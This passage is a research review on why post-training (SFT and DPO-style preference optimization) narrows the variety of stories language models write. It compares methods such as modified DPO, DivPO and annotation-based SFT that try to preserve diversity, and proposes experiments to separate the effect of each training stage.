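Chung and colleagues modified DPO, which they applied to a model that had been through SFT, and ORPO, a related method that starts from a base model. Their best model, a Llama 3.1 8B trained with the modified DPO, wrote stories about as varied as the human ones, with quality close to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the new training made texts 23% more diverse and lowered quality scores by 5%. Given a line about a frightened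 new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the modified Llama wrote about bear princes and an underwater kingdom.

The Reddit stories may have taught the model this range, so the result isn't evidence that an ordinary aligned Llama still has it. The comparison with ordinary DPO is more useful, because if both versions learn from the same stories and only the weighted one stays varied, the way DPO uses its examples must be causing some of the narrowing.

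In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues proposed a different change, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which keeps the DPO loss but changes which pairs go into it. The preferred response in each pair is unusual and the rejected one is common, so the model learns to move away from its stock answers. Song describes DivPO as a filter that keeps good but rare responses. Chung and colleagues write that DivPO increased diversity but somewhat reduced quality. In their own comparison, DivPO and weighting by deviation had similar quality, except that weighting by deviation did worse when there were very few stories per premise. They fixed this by adjusting the objective or using better stories.

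*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that rewards quality and semantic diversity together. The method uses determinantal point processes, which favour sets of responses whose vectors span a large volume. STARS similarly favours a large volume when it steers activations.

All these methods might improve a diversity score without making the stories feel very different. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arc of a story and its type of opening, two features that embeddings can miss. Variety in both still collapsed in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A set of stories could have a bear prince, an underwater kingdom and a haunted castle, and still all begin the same way and end with the same quiet hope. The paper's preliminary explanation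 is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward. If that is right, adding a bonus for distance between embeddings leaves those preferences in place.

### Changing SFT

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* changes SFT instead, and the models it trains don't go through preference optimization. The researchers first found that asking existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for up to 32 stories in one request made the stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models'. They then tried to prevent this loss of variety during training.

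Their method separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. If $z$ is a short note on the content, such as a topic, a place and some characters, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where $R$ is the probability of each note and $Q$ the probability of the text given the note. Ordinary SFT changes both. If the examples cover only a few kinds of story, the model learns to write well and also learns to write only those kinds. The researchers want SFT to change $Q$ and leave $R$ as it was after pre-training, so they proceed as follows:

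1. Another language model writes notes for the pre-training documents, and the new model learns to produce a note before each passage.
2. During SFT, the examples also include notes, but almost none of the training signal comes from them.
3. When someone asks for a story, the model writes a note first and then a story that follows it.

The experiments used three sizes of model trained from scratch and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data from Tulu 3. The models were asked to write a story beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other features, and the diversity score is the average entropy of those labels.

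| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with notes | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, writing without a note | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The notes prevented about 85% of the drop in the largest model, the figure the paper highlights, but only 56% in the middle one. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the advantage over ordinary SFT in the largest model was half as big at the same temperature (8.10 against 7.39). The paper reports more diversity at similar story quality, and scores on general tests barely changed (62.3% against 62.4% for the largest model). The models are small, though, and their stories are rough. One printed example jumps from a rise in crime to a decline in medicine.

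The last row of the table shows that when a model trained with notes skips the note, its stories are about as repetitive as those after ordinary SFT. They are slightly more repetitive at the two smaller sizes and slightly less at the largest. The variety in that model is therefore suppressed, since the same weights produce varied stories when the model first writes down what the story will be about and narrow ones when it doesn't.

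Ordinary aligned models may not have kept as much variety. When the researchers used notes only in SFT, after normal pre-training, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. They conclude that post-training alone can't recover the effect. But they changed two things at once in that run, because they also trained the model to imitate the notes in the SFT data, which the main method avoids.

### Stories on topics missing from the training data

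An experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing held-out themes in creative writing. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models on about 200,000 short stories by GPT-4o mini, restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics. The five-topic set covered space exploration, gardens, talking animals, treasure hunts and hidden treasures. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's own stories followed the variety in the data, but with notes it depended much less on the data. Restricting the type of narrator instead hardly affected the model with notes.

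The topics beyond those five can't have come from the fine-tuning stories, so the model with notes must have kept them from pre-training. This shows that a different kind of SFT preserves variety, but not whether the model that went through ordinary SFT still had the other topics in its weights.

Retraining that narrowed model would better show whether the missing topics were destroyed or only suppressed. Researchers could fine-tune it briefly on stories about ten of the missing topics and count how often the other 33 reappear. If those 33 come back quickly, ordinary SFT had only suppressed them. As a control, a model that never saw stories on those topics in pre-training should learn them more slowly or not at all. None of the studies here runs this experiment with stories, jokes or poems. Spectrum Tuning's result for aligned models is the closest substitute.

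### Preventing a collapse and finding its cause

The modified versions of DPO show that preference optimization doesn't have to make stories as repetitive as it usually does, but not that it was the main cause of the lost diversity. Suppose a base model has a diversity score of 0.50, SFT lowers it to 0.30, and ordinary DPO lowers it to 0.20. A modified DPO that ends at 0.40 would make the finished model twice as diverse as ordinary DPO does, even though ordinary DPO caused only a third of the original drop. The modified version's bonus for unusual stories would have made up for some of the diversity lost in SFT.

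The SFT results are stronger evidence about cause, because the narrowing appeared in models that had no preference optimization. In the experiment with notes, SFT alone lowered the largest model's score from 8.56 to 6.88. This drop doesn't measure how much variety a later DPO stage would have removed.

Separating the effects of SFT and preference optimization would take four versions of one model, with ordinary or modified SFT followed by ordinary or modified preference optimization. If the version with modified SFT and ordinary DPO still wrote repetitive stories, preference optimization would be enough to cause the repetition without ordinary SFT.
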